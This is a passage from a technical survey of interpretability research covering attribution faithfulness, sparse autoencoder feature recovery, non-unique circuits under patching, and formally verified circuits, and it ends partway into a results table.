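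Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) build the idea into pretraining in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They call an attribution faithful if its scores predict the effect of every intervention in a stated family to within a tolerance (agreement), and if the model was trained on the altered states those interventions produce or explicitly regularised for them (validity). A surrogate with a perfect R² on masked outputs therefore still fails if the network was neither trained on such masks nor regularised for them.

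Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, learns to restore text in which a random share of the tokens, from none to all, is masked, so randomly masked text resembles its training data. Its average benchmark performance is within about 10% of that of open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation, so the approach is practical at that size.

A valid explanation can still disagree with the results of masking. The paper defines input attribution as the change in the output when one token is masked, known as the leave-one-out score. This score matches the effect of masking a single token by definition, but it can be badly wrong for sets of tokens. In the three-feature example, it predicts −4 for the fully masked input, while the true output is 0. Agreement on sets therefore has to be tested. Because the definition of agreement covers every intervention in the family, testing a random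 sample can only estimate how often the error exceeds the tolerance.

### Explaining one model through another

Many companies offer their models only through an interface that hides the internals, so researchers often study open models and hope that the findings carry over. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do, using eleven Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini models. On 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages, they recorded each model's log-odds for "yes" over "no" and how these changed when they removed one sentence at a time. They measured agreement between models by r², the squared correlation.

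| Median agreement between pairs of models | r² |
|---|---|
| Answers (log-odds) | 0.718 |
| Effects of removing a sentence | 0.451 |
| Effects of removing a word | 0.168 |

Shuffling the sentence effects gave an r² of 0.175, and repeating the measurement on the same model gave at least 0.913, so the models share some of these effects but far from all.

Part of the gap between the first two rows comes from pooling questions whose answer is "true" with those whose answer is "false". Two models that both separate true statements from false ones will have correlated log-odds even if their confidence varies independently within each group. The medians for answers and sentence effects were 0.498 and 0.428 among the "true" questions, and 0.407 and 0.429 among the "false" ones.

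An open model can still sometimes help identify which sentences influence a closed model. When one sentence strongly supported Qwen 2.5-14B's answer, it was also the most influential sentence for GPT-4o 82% of the time, compared with 29% by chance and 63% for a method that counts shared words. On the other two-thirds of the questions, the figure was 47%. Attention patterns agreed closely between open models, with a median r² of 0.904, but predicted almost none of the sentence effects (0.002).

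The study covers only short fixed answers and requires log-probabilities, so it excluded Claude and GPT-5 models. When log-probabilities are available, an experimenter can test a borrowed explanation on the closed model itself, with one query per removed sentence.

### SHAP on autoencoder features

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, applied similar tests inside GPT-2 Small. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's activations using a few active features from a large dictionary. Their dictionary had 32,768 features from one layer. They trained a classifier to predict a film review's sentiment from these features and used SHAP to score each feature's contribution. To measure the features' real effects, they altered features inside GPT-2 and recorded how its preference for "wonderful"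 over "awful" changed.

When the classifier was a small neural network, SHAP and two gradient-based methods agreed fairly well with one another (rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80). They agreed less with the measured effects. For SHAP, the correlation was 0.28 for the size of the effect and −0.16 for its direction, the latter not statistically significant. Agreement between explanation methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them is right.

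The researchers then made 100 pairs of sentences for each of two kinds of edit, so that they knew what had changed. One edit deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, and the other added a sentiment clause to a neutral sentence. They measured how well SHAP scores distinguished randomly chosen features from those whose activation had changed, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Edit | GPT-2's preference moved the expected way | SHAP score |
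|---|---|---|
| Sentiment clause added | 70% | 0.792 |
| Sentiment word removed | 77% | 0.520 |

SHAP performed clearly better than chance on insertions but barely better on removals, although GPT-2 responded to removals slightly more often. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that deleting a word shifts many features by amounts too small to detect individually. They conclude that finding nothing in a removal test is weak evidence that no feature carries the effect.

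In the insertion test, SHAP scores averaged over 2,000 other reviews did exactly as well as scores computed for the sentence itself, so the method may have been picking out features that usually signal sentiment without explaining the particular sentence. The experiment is also limited to one small model, one layer and one task.

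## Recovering internal features with sparse autoencoders

The SHAP test on GPT-2 took its 32,768 autoencoder features as given. Whether a sparse autoencoder finds the features a network uses is a separate recovery problem, with much the same mathematics as recovering interactions from masks. Researchers who study activations use "feature" to mean a direction in a layer's activation space, such as one that represents "written in French", rather than a piece of the input.

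### More features than dimensions

In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives an example with two features and one dimension. Each feature is independently on (1) or off (0), and the layer stores only the difference, f₁ − f₂. A decoder with a threshold reports feature 1 when the difference is positive and feature 2 when it is negative. It fails only when both features are on, because the difference is then 0, the same as when both are off. If each feature is on 1% of the time, this happens once in 10,000 inputs, and the decoder explains 99% of each feature's variance. A linear decoder explains at most 50%, however rare the features are.

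The hypothesis is that an activation x with N entries equals Dz. The dictionary D has one column for each of K features, with K larger than N. The code z lists how strongly each feature is active and is k-sparse for some small k.

A sparse autoencoder estimates both D and z from a large sample of activations. Its encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix and sets most of the results to zero, for example by keeping only the k largest (the TopK rule). Its decoder multiplies this code by a learned dictionary. Training minimises the squared error between the activation and its reconstruction, often with an l1 penalty on the code. The true features are unknown, so training does not compare the learned features with them.

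### Finding the codes when the dictionary is known

The spark of a dictionary D is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. If the spark is above 2k, no activation has two different k-sparse codes. To see why, suppose Dz = Dz′, where z and z′ are both k-sparse. Then D(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2k non-zero entries. If z and z′ differed, those entries would give a linear dependence among at most 2k columns, which is impossible when the spark is above 2k. Conversely, if the spark is 2k or less, some set of at most 2k columns is linearly dependent, and moving half the terms of that dependence to the other side of the equation gives two different k-sparse codes for the same activation.

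Any N + 1 vectors in N dimensions are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most N + 1. In two dimensions, k-sparse codes can therefore be unique only for k = 1. For example, in a dictionary with the columns (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1)/√5 and (1, 2)/√5, the activation (3, 3) is 3 times the first column plus 3 times the second, and also √5 times the third plus √5 times the fourth. An l1 penalty selects the last two columns even if the network used the first two, because their coefficients sum to 2√5, which is less than 6.

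In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) embed a plane like this in a larger space. They construct a dictionary for which any continuous encoder that uses the plane can be replaced by another with the same reconstruction error but different active features. So the codes may differ between training runs even if every run finds the same dictionary.

Even unique codes can be hard to compute, and tolerating small errors requires a stronger condition, such as low coherence or restricted isometry. With a suitable dictionary, l1 minimisation finds k-sparse codes once N is on the order of k·ln(K/k). By contrast, Shi and colleagues report that a single linear map needs N to be nearly proportional to k². For 40 active features among 4,096, with all constants set to 1, k·ln(K/k) is about 185 and k² is 1,600. A small language model with 768 dimensions falls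 between these values. The usual encoder is a linear map plus a threshold, so it can do better than a linear map alone, but the survey gives no general bound for it.

### Learning the dictionary

When the dictionary is unknown, the order and scale of its columns are arbitrary. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, prove that the directions are otherwise identifiable if coefficients are never negative and four conditions hold:

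- Each activation contains at most a fixed number of features.
- When a feature is present, its average coefficient is not too small.
- Of the activations that contain one feature, the share that also contain any other given feature is far below 1/√n, where n is the number of features.
- The directions of different features are nearly perpendicular.

Any other dictionary that meets these conditions and reproduces the data either has the same directions or splits some of them into several finer ones. The theorem doesn't require knowing n in advance.

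Features of language are unlikely to satisfy the limit on co-occurrence. With 65,536 features, 1/√n is 0.4%, but a feature for "dog" would presumably appear with a feature for "animal" nearly every time. Suppose it always does, and the two directions are perpendicular. The true dictionary then uses two active features to represent a dog, with an l1 penalty of 2. A dictionary with one column for "animal" and another for "animal plus dog" uses only one, with a penalty of √2. Both reconstruct every activation exactly, so training favours the second dictionary, whose "animal" feature is inactive on dogs. Shi and colleagues call this effect absorption and report an example from the language model Gemma 2, where a feature for words beginning with S did not activate on "short".

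Chen and colleagues also prove that a simplified training algorithm finds every feature with high probability. They additionally assume that the true directions are random Gaussian vectors, that features are about equally common, and that the autoencoder is very wide. The bounds imply that the theorem needs at least roughly n^1.5 neurons for n features, or 262,000 for 4,096 features, although far fewer were enough in simulations. In a simulation with 256 features, recovery fell sharply as co-occurrence approached 1/√n, or about 6%.

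The version they ran on the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B has no such theorem. It reconstructed activations about as well as TopK, and its features were more consistent between training runs than TopK's. Autoencoders with an l1 penalty had even more consistent features in three of four comparisons. These comparisons cover only the neurons with the strongest or most selective responses, about 33 or 200 out of 66,000.

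Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion. They study autoencoders that use the same weights to encode and decode, with no bias and no sparsity penalty. When overlapping directions form opposite pairs or regular polygons, the true dictionary minimises the reconstruction error, but the codes can still be wrong. In one example, three features have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The true code (0.5, 1.0, 0.8) produces the activation (0.5, 0.2), but the optimal autoencoder returns (0.5, 0.2, 0). This code reconstructs the activation perfectly, yet it misses the third feature and shrinks the strongest to a fifth of its true value. No decoder could reliably recover the true code from this activation alone, because both codes produce it.

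They prove full recovery only in the limit where two features are almost never active together. For 4,096 independent and equally common features to have at most one active 99% of the time, each must appear only about once in 27,500 activations. About 86% of activations would then contain no features, whereas autoencoders for language models typically use dozens of features per activation. Their result is compatible with Chen and colleagues' theorem, because opposite directions violate its requirement that directions be nearly perpendicular.

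### A better-conditioned dictionary and a stronger encoder

Nelson and colleagues call an autoencoder identifiable if independent training runs produce nearly the same dictionary and the same codes, up to order and sign. Measuring this doesn't require knowing the true features. They argue that standard autoencoders may lack both a dictionary well-conditioned enough to make the codes unique and an encoder able to find those codes.

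Checking restricted isometry for every set of columns is infeasible, so they require it only for the sets of columns for features active in either of two observed activations. They prove that two autoencoders with this property and low reconstruction error have nearly the same dictionary and codes, provided that features appear in sufficiently varied combinations and strengths. While formalising the proof in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, they found that their original assumption about varied strengths was too weak and strengthened it.

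For k = 40, the theorem's constants allow an error of at most about 0.7% of an activation's length, even in the best case. The paper's most accurate autoencoder on the language model Pythia-160M had a typical error of about 38%, so the theorem does not cover it. But meeting the limit is sufficient, not necessary, for autoencoders to learn nearly the same dictionary, since those with a typical error of about 3% on synthetic data still had almost identical dictionaries.

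Their remedy is to allow negative coefficients, so the dictionary doesn't need separate columns for opposite directions, and to penalise overlap among columns that are likely to be active together. They also replace the one-step encoder with one that refines its code over five steps. The table shows results as these changes are added one at a time. Dictionary agreement is the average cosine similarity between matched columns from two runs. Code overlap is the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

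| Version | Synthetic: squared error | Synthetic: dictionary agreement | Synthetic: code overlap | Pythia: squared error | Pythia: dictionary agreement | Pythia: code overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| Negative coefficients allowed | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| Overlap penalty added | 0.318 | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
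| Five-step encoder added | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

On synthetic data the remedy worked almost perfectly, although the true codes had both positive and negative coefficients, which put TopK at a disadvantage. On Pythia, allowing negative coefficients raised the overlap from about 23 of 40 active features to about 31, but the other two changes lowered it again. The overlap penalty did help a standard sparse-coding algorithm find consistent codes from the learned dictionaries, so it improved the dictionaries' conditioning without helping the encoder. The five-step version had the lowest error and the least agreement between runs. Nelson and colleagues attribute this mainly to optimisation difficulties.

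All this assumes that activations are linear mixtures of sparse features. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) study when training would produce such activations, using a classifier whose labels depend on hidden variables z through a matrix A\*, followed by a linear readout. If the layer before the readout has at least as many dimensions as the rank of the map from z to the label scores, then at every optimum of the training loss, the layer's activations equal a linear function Az, apart from components that the readout ignores. A preserves exactly the information that determines the label scores, so A and A\* send the same vectors to zero. Spark depends only on those vectors, so if A\* has a spark above 2k, A does too, and every k-sparse z is recoverable.

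With fewer dimensions, the best encoder is generally nonlinear, and no linear dictionary describes it exactly. In simulations with a rank of eight, nonlinear encoders outperformed linear ones at two, four and six dimensions, and both had close to zero error with eight or more. The theorem assumes that training reaches a global optimum. It covers only the layer that feeds the readout, whereas researchers often attach autoencoders to middle layers. It also proves that the codes are unique only when A is known, but an autoencoder has to learn A.

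### Good reconstruction without the right features

Synthetic data provide the most direct way to test whether low reconstruction error means that an autoencoder has found the true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 features active on average. They gave four autoencoder designs the correct dictionary size and sparsity, and counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some learned direction was above 0.8.

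When all features were equally common, three of the four designs explained roughly 70% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, which sets the number of active features per batch instead of per activation, found 3 of the 3,200. TopK found 99.9% from the same kind of data, so the data contained enough information and the difference came from the design. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. Explaining 71% of the variance is respectable by the field's standards. Shi and colleagues cite at least 65% for the dictionaries Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet.

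An encoder can improve its reconstruction by using the wrong features. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 benchmark with 16,384 true directions in 768 dimensions. Encoders based on matching pursuit, a sparse-coding algorithm, reconstructed the activations well but recovered the features poorly, because they exploited overlaps between the true directions. Something similar could explain why the five-step encoder did worse on Pythia. The training objective can also favour the wrong dictionary. In another of the survey's examples, the data had two true features in 100 dimensions, yet a random dictionary of 1,000 features had a lower total of error and sparsity penalty than the best two-feature dictionary.

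Researchers can test sparse autoencoders on real activations from networks trained on chess games, because they know which board properties to look for. The best autoencoders scored 0.48 for how well single features identified those properties, while linear classifiers trained with labels scored 0.98. The network had clearly stored the information, but the autoencoders had not isolated much of it.

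### Tests when the true features are unknown

Most networks have no list of true features to compare with. One alternative is to replace a layer's activations with their reconstructions and measure how much the model's loss rises. This comes closer to testing what the network does than squared error, which favours high-variance directions whether or not they affect the output. Shi and colleagues cite a dictionary that used 593 features for a layer's highest-variance direction, even though that direction had no effect on the output after the first position in the text. A dictionary trained partly on the model's output used two features for the same direction.

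Researchers often report the result as "loss recovered". Removing the activations raises the model's loss, and this score is the share of that increase avoided by using the reconstructions instead. The score depends on how the activations are removed. Suppose the loss is normally 3.0 and rises to 3.3 with reconstructions. If setting the activations to zero gives a loss of 9, the score is 95%, but if replacing them with their average gives 5, the score is 85%. A good score also doesn't show that the features are right. In Nelson and colleagues' comparison on Pythia, the five-step encoder gave the lowest loss, 3.906 against 3.974 for TopK, but its runs agreed least with one another.

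If there is one true dictionary, runs that find it must agree, but agreement is weak evidence that they have found it. Two runs can make the same absorption error because that error improves the objective. They can also agree because they started alike, which is how Shi and colleagues explain one method's apparent stability. Disagreement is ambiguous too. Shi and colleagues describe a study in which the features that changed between runs lay mostly in subspaces that stayed the same. This would happen if the runs found the same plane but different pairs of columns within it, as in the two-dimensional example above.

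Korznikov and colleagues also compared trained autoencoders with three partly random versions on two language models. The first version fixed the decoder's directions at random values, the second fixed the encoder's, and the third let the decoder's directions change only as long as their cosine similarity with their starting values stayed at 0.8 or more.

| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
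| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding a named concept with one feature | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The automated interpretability score measures how well a language model can predict a feature's activity from a short description. Cui and colleagues reported that giving some dimensions more weight in the reconstruction error raised a similar score by an average of 3.8 percentage points. Partly random and trained autoencoders differ by about the same amount here, so the gain is weak evidence that the weighting helps recover features.

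These baselines cast more doubt on particular scores than on autoencoders themselves. They are only partly random, because training still adjusts everything that is not fixed. A direction held to a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction can still turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature that was initially perpendicular to it. The closest of 73,728 random directions to a given feature in 2,304 dimensions, the sizes used for Gemma 2, would reach only about 0.1. Harder tests also separate the baselines from fully trained autoencoders. Shi and colleagues note that the gap widens when a test may use five features instead of one, and that dictionaries with a frozen random decoder do markedly worse at controlling GPT-2's behaviour on a grammatical task.

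### From features to the function

Even a perfect dictionary would describe only what a layer represents, not how later layers use it. Two networks could have the same features A and B in one layer but use them differently in the next. The next layer might respond only when both features are active in the first network, and when exactly one is active in the second. The two networks would have the same dictionaries and codes for the layer containing A and B, but their outputs would differ.

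Shi and colleagues use a counting argument to show how much a feature dictionary can leave out. If only a few features are active at once, the number of dimensions a layer needs to represent them grows with the logarithm of the number of features. Suppose a layer represents 1,000 features this way, and the network design can assign the ANDs of 1,000 different pairs of them to 1,000 outputs in any order. There are 1,000! possible orders, so the parameters need about 8,500 bits to specify which one the network computes. The dictionary for the layer that holds the original features contains none of this information.

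The masking methods can in principle provide it by masking the active features of an activation instead of words. But 40 active features have about 1.1 trillion subsets, so the experimenter again has to rely on the interactions being sparse.

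## Different circuits that pass the same faithfulness tests

Researchers use circuits to describe how one part of a network uses the output of another, which a feature dictionary leaves out. They judge a circuit mainly by whether it reproduces the full network's outputs. Quite different circuits in the same network can pass this test, so passing it does not make a circuit the only explanation.

### How patching tests a circuit

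The most studied circuit in a language model is one that Kevin Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model should continue with "Mary", a task called indirect object identification. A typical test has four steps:

1. Run the model on this clean prompt and record how much higher it scores "Mary" than "John".
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt with the same structure but three unrelated names, and store the activations.
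3. Run the clean prompt again, replacing everything outside the circuit with the stored activations.
4. Compare the outputs of the first and third runs.

If "Mary" still scores higher than the alternative, the circuit carries enough information for the task. A complementary test patches only the circuit, which should destroy the model's performance.

In masking terms, the network's n components are the features, the stored activations are the neutral value, and a circuit is a mask. The main test compares the output under that mask with the output when every component is kept. It therefore checks only two of the 2^n possible masks, and many others may give the same output as the circuit.

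### Two paths to one output

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example in which the input X is 0 or 1, two internal nodes A and B each copy X, and the output is A OR B. Patching sets every node outside the circuit being tested to 0.

| Circuit | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, with A set to 1 | X = 0, with B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (the full network) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
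| A alone | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three circuits perfectly pass the usual faithfulness test, shown in the first two columns of outputs. A formal proof that A alone matches the network on every input would be correct, and so would the same proof for B.

If we select the smallest circuit, we exclude the full network, which is the only circuit that shows both paths, and we still can't choose between A and B. Swapping these two nodes doesn't change the network, so no rule that treats them alike can break the tie.

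The last two columns distinguish the candidates. When an experimenter sets B to 1, the network outputs 1 whatever the input. The circuit with A alone has no B to set, so it still outputs 0 when X is 0, which rules it out. Setting A to 1 rules out the circuit with B alone in the same way. Adding such interventions can shrink the set of explanations that fit exactly, but never enlarge it.

The choice of patch matters even here. If the experimenter replaces a removed node with its value on the opposite input instead of with 0, the circuit with A alone computes X OR (1 − X). This is always 1, so the circuit fails when X is 0, and only the full network passes.

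Large networks contain redundancy too. When researchers disable an important attention head, other heads sometimes perform its function instead. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that which paths are redundant can depend on the input, and that finding interventions to separate them is an open problem.

### Enumerating circuits in small networks

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested uniqueness in networks small enough to examine exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit as a standalone network and called a circuit perfect if it made no errors. For each perfect circuit, they then searched layer by layer for ways to read every neuron as a logic gate, keeping only readings consistent with the activations.

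They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in all. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that could implement their steps. They tested each candidate match with interchange interventions, which copy a neuron's activation from a run on one input into a run on another. In a perfect match, the output changes exactly as it would if the corresponding variable in the algorithm were swapped. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

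These totals overstate how many different mechanisms there are. A perfect circuit usually stays perfect when it gains a harmless connection, so many circuits on such a list probably contain others on it. Some algorithms also differ only in labelling. In the paper's full list of matches for a second XOR network, one formula is "A or B, and not both" and another is "neither both nor none". They use the same pairs of neurons, with each neuron's 0 and 1 swapped. Other differences are real, since the first formula has two matches that place "A or B" in different neurons.

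As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches between algorithms and neurons rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks with no valid explanation. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match. The search skipped circuits that kept more than 70% of the network, so the true number of circuit interpretations is higher.

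Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. Adding noise to the training inputs produced fewer perfect circuits but more interpretations overall, and did not significantly change the number of matches. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers. Combining any of these with all the earlier layers gives a perfect circuit for the full network, so the full network has at least 3,209 perfect circuits.

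### Scores that depend on the patch

Before these uniqueness studies, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) showed that the same circuit can pass or fail depending on details of the test. It re-examined the circuit for indirect object identification, which recovered 87% of the full model's lead for the correct name in the original test. That test patched whole components with average activations at particular word positions.

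Patching individual connections instead, which better matches how the original researchers specified the circuit, raised the median score to well over 100%. A score above 100% means the circuit gives the correct name a larger lead than the full model does. Patching at every position lowered the scores, and some combinations of choices gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit ranked the wrong name above the correct one.

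Even the order of averaging and dividing affects the score. Suppose the full model's lead is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, while the circuit's lead is 2 and 1.5. Dividing the circuit's average lead by the model's gives 70%, but averaging the percentages for each prompt, 50% and 150%, gives 100%. The original work used the first method, and the second gave substantially higher scores. Scores also varied widely between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so the average can be good even when the circuit behaves differently from the model on many prompts.

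To find out whether there is a correct choice, Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that computes what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One connection carries only the position of each character, which is the same in every prompt of a given length. Patching that connection with activations from another prompt changes nothing, so the circuit can omit it, but patching it with zeros destroys the position information, so the circuit must include it. Each circuit is correct for its own kind of patch, and three discovery algorithms recovered the correct circuit perfectly when they used the matching patch.

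Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of another such choice in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. Apparent accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher under a lenient test that keeps every outgoing connection of any component the circuit uses than under a strict test that keeps only the connections specified in the circuit.

### Whether different circuits behave differently

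Circuits could differ in their connections and still do the same thing, as A and B do in the two-path example. Bayat Makou and colleagues found evidence for this in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to continue a repeated sequence of unrelated words. The researchers took the words from four frequency bands, from rare to very common, plus a mixed control, and extracted 75 circuits with one algorithm.

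They measured overlap as the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Overlap averaged 37% to 76% between bands, depending on the model, and only slightly more, 39% to 80%, between repeated extractions from the same band. Connections found for just one band improved accuracy on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own band. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most bands alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy. The researchers conclude that the algorithm draws from a set of interchangeable circuits.

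Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reaches the opposite conclusion for circuits found with different settings. The August paper asks whether two competent auditors would file the same explanation of a model under the European Union's AI Act. It covers only GPT-2 Small and indirect object identification, but it varies seven analytic choices, with every option taken from a published implementation:

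- the objective used to find the circuit (seven options, one of which crashed)
- how to replace activations (seven)
- the corrupted prompts (four)
- the metric used to score the circuit (four)
- the threshold for accepting it (three)
- the prompt format (two)
- the random seed, which selects the prompts (five)

Some combinations were redundant, which left 15,840 to run. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that met its threshold. The median overlap between two circuits was 4%. This is weaker evidence that the circuits differ than it seems, because they ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. A 10-connection circuit that lies entirely inside a 10,000-connection one has an overlap of only 0.1%. Given the sizes Mahale reports, about 47% of pairs could not have overlapped by more than 4%, whatever connections they contained.

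A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers dominate and how widely the computation is spread. The statements differed for 73.2% of pairs. The most common statement (41.1% of circuits) was that the early layers dominate, and the next (28.5%) was that the late layers do. Holding the scoring metric constant reduced the disagreement to 59.4%. Comparing only circuits of equal size, and dropping size from the statement, reduced it to 27.1%. The rate for random circuits of matching sizes was 38.2%, so the discovered circuits contain information about the model.

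To test whether the circuits were interchangeable, Mahale compared which examples each one got right. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60% of examples, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.015. Kappa is 0 when two circuits agree as often as expected by chance given their accuracies, and 1 when they always agree. The circuits therefore got similar numbers of examples right, but the examples they got right overlapped little more than expected by chance.

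This is weaker evidence of rival explanations than it appears. The smallest circuits, a third of the total, got about half the examples right, so they barely perform the task. They could still qualify because just over half of all the circuits came from a metric that measures how much removing a circuit harms performance, which doesn't require the circuit to work alone. The largest circuits were about 95% accurate and agreed on 92% of examples, close to the 90.5% expected if their errors were independent. The paper also doesn't describe a common set of prompts for this comparison, and the seed changes which prompts an analysis uses. Comparing results from different prompts would push kappa towards zero whatever the circuits did.

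The two studies are compatible. Bayat Makou and colleagues used one algorithm with fixed settings for each model, and in the four larger models every circuit kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. Mahale mixed settings that test different things about the model, as the compiled transformer shows, and included circuits that perform poorly.

### Using an explanation that is not unique

One reply is that an explanation can be useful without being unique. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics use different basic quantities but make identical predictions. How far this reply helps depends on what the explanation is used for. In the two-path network, the circuit with A alone predicts every output correctly, but an engineer who removes A to switch off the behaviour will fail because it continues through B.

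In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) look for reasons to prefer one explanation over another that fits equally well. They begin with two contradictory published explanations of the same model on an algorithmic task. Their criteria include simplicity, success on new data, and being hard to vary, meaning that no small edit improves the balance between accuracy and complexity. On ordinary inputs, the circuits with A alone and B alone tie on all three, and both are simpler than the full network. The full network does better on new data only if those data include interventions on A and B.

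Richer interventions are therefore the more direct remedy, but they have limits. All 159 matches in the XOR network had passed every interchange intervention on their algorithms' variables. The choice of interventions also changes what a good score means. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives the example of swapping each internal coordinate with a chosen probability. A probability of 0.5 tests a much more demanding claim than the mild disturbance of 0.1. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) instead examines when two explanations are equivalent, accepting that explanations at different levels of abstraction will differ.

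A third approach treats a circuit as a statistical estimate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends stating which interventions an explanation should predict, which explanations were candidates and how the study measured error. If several candidates fit, researchers should report all of them. They should also run the same method on a randomised network, to check that it doesn't find an equally good explanation where there is nothing to explain.

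Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, who also worked on the XOR experiments, measured how much circuits vary in larger models in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025). Using GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, they resampled the prompts 100 times and extracted a new circuit each time. The average overlap was 56%. Changing the settings could reduce the overlap further. On a year-comparison task, two circuits found with different settings in the instruction-tuned Llama model disagreed with the full model on 19% and 20% of prompts, but their overlap was only 8.6%. The researchers tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average overlap under resampling exceeds 80%.

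As with autoencoders, however, neither agreement nor disagreement between runs shows whether there is only one right answer. In the two-path network, an algorithm that always tries to remove B first will return A every time, so its runs overlap 100%, even though B is an equally good answer.

### Why interaction coefficients do not have this problem

AND and parity coefficients are unique once the experimenter has fixed the input, the features, the neutral value and the output to record. In the two-path network with X = 1 and a neutral value of 0, the mask that keeps neither A nor B gives an output of 0, and the masks that keep A, B or both give 1. The AND effects are therefore 1 for A, 1 for B and −1 for the pair. The experimenter doesn't have to choose between A and B, and the −1 shows that they are redundant.

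The AND expansion depends on the neutral value, as the choice of circuit does. With X = 0 and removed nodes set to 1, the same four masks give outputs of 1, 1, 1 and 0. The expansion then has a constant of 1, an effect of −1 for the pair, and no effect for A or B alone. Each table of outputs has only one correct AND expansion.

This uniqueness holds only for a complete expansion that uses one kind of term. It disappears when an experimenter mixes AND and OR terms, which is why repeated fits to the same BERT model gave different lists of terms. A complete expansion also requires the model's output under every possible mask, whereas a circuit test measures only a few of those outputs. Mahale's graph of GPT-2 Small has 32,491 connections, far too many to test every combination.

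## Circuits proved to match the network

For small networks, verification software can prove that a circuit stays close to the full network on every input in a region, not just the tested ones. Another approach, called compact proofs, uses an explanation of how a model works to prove a lower bound on its accuracy.

### Stacking the network and the circuit

Hadad, Katz and Bassan take the first approach in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*. Let f_G(z) be the full network's output on input z, and f_C(z | α) the output of circuit C when the components outside it have the fixed values α. The circuit is input-robust, for a chosen patch α and tolerance δ, if

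‖f_C(z | α) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every input z in the region Z.

It is patching-robust if, for each reference input x,

‖f_C(x | α) − f_G(x)‖ ≤ δ for every α that the outside components produce on some input in Z.

Input robustness varies the input and holds the patch fixed, while patching robustness does the reverse.

To check input robustness, the method joins a copy of the circuit to the full network at a shared input, and a verifier bounds the difference between their outputs. Sharing the input can give a tighter bound than bounding each output separately. For example, if the network outputs z and the circuit outputs z + 0.1, for z between 0 and 1, bounding the difference directly gives 0.1. Separate bounds would be 0 to 1 and 0.1 to 1.1, which allow a difference of up to 1.1.

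The verifier, α,β-CROWN, encloses each nonlinear step between straight lines and carries the resulting bounds through the layers. If the final bound is too loose, the verifier splits the problem into cases, such as a neuron being on or off. The search for a circuit starts with the full network and goes through the components in turn, removing each one only if the verifier proves that the difference stays within δ.

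### Circuits in four vision networks

Hadad and colleagues tested this on four small networks. The components were neurons in the handwritten-digit task and convolutional filters in the other tasks. Each circuit had to match the network on three test images and on every image in which no pixel differed from one of them by more than a given radius. For comparison, they ran the same search but checked each circuit only on the three images.

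| Task | Components | Radius | Size, checked on three images | Size, certified | First kind that failed certification | Time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 72 | 0.015 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 53.5% | 50 min |
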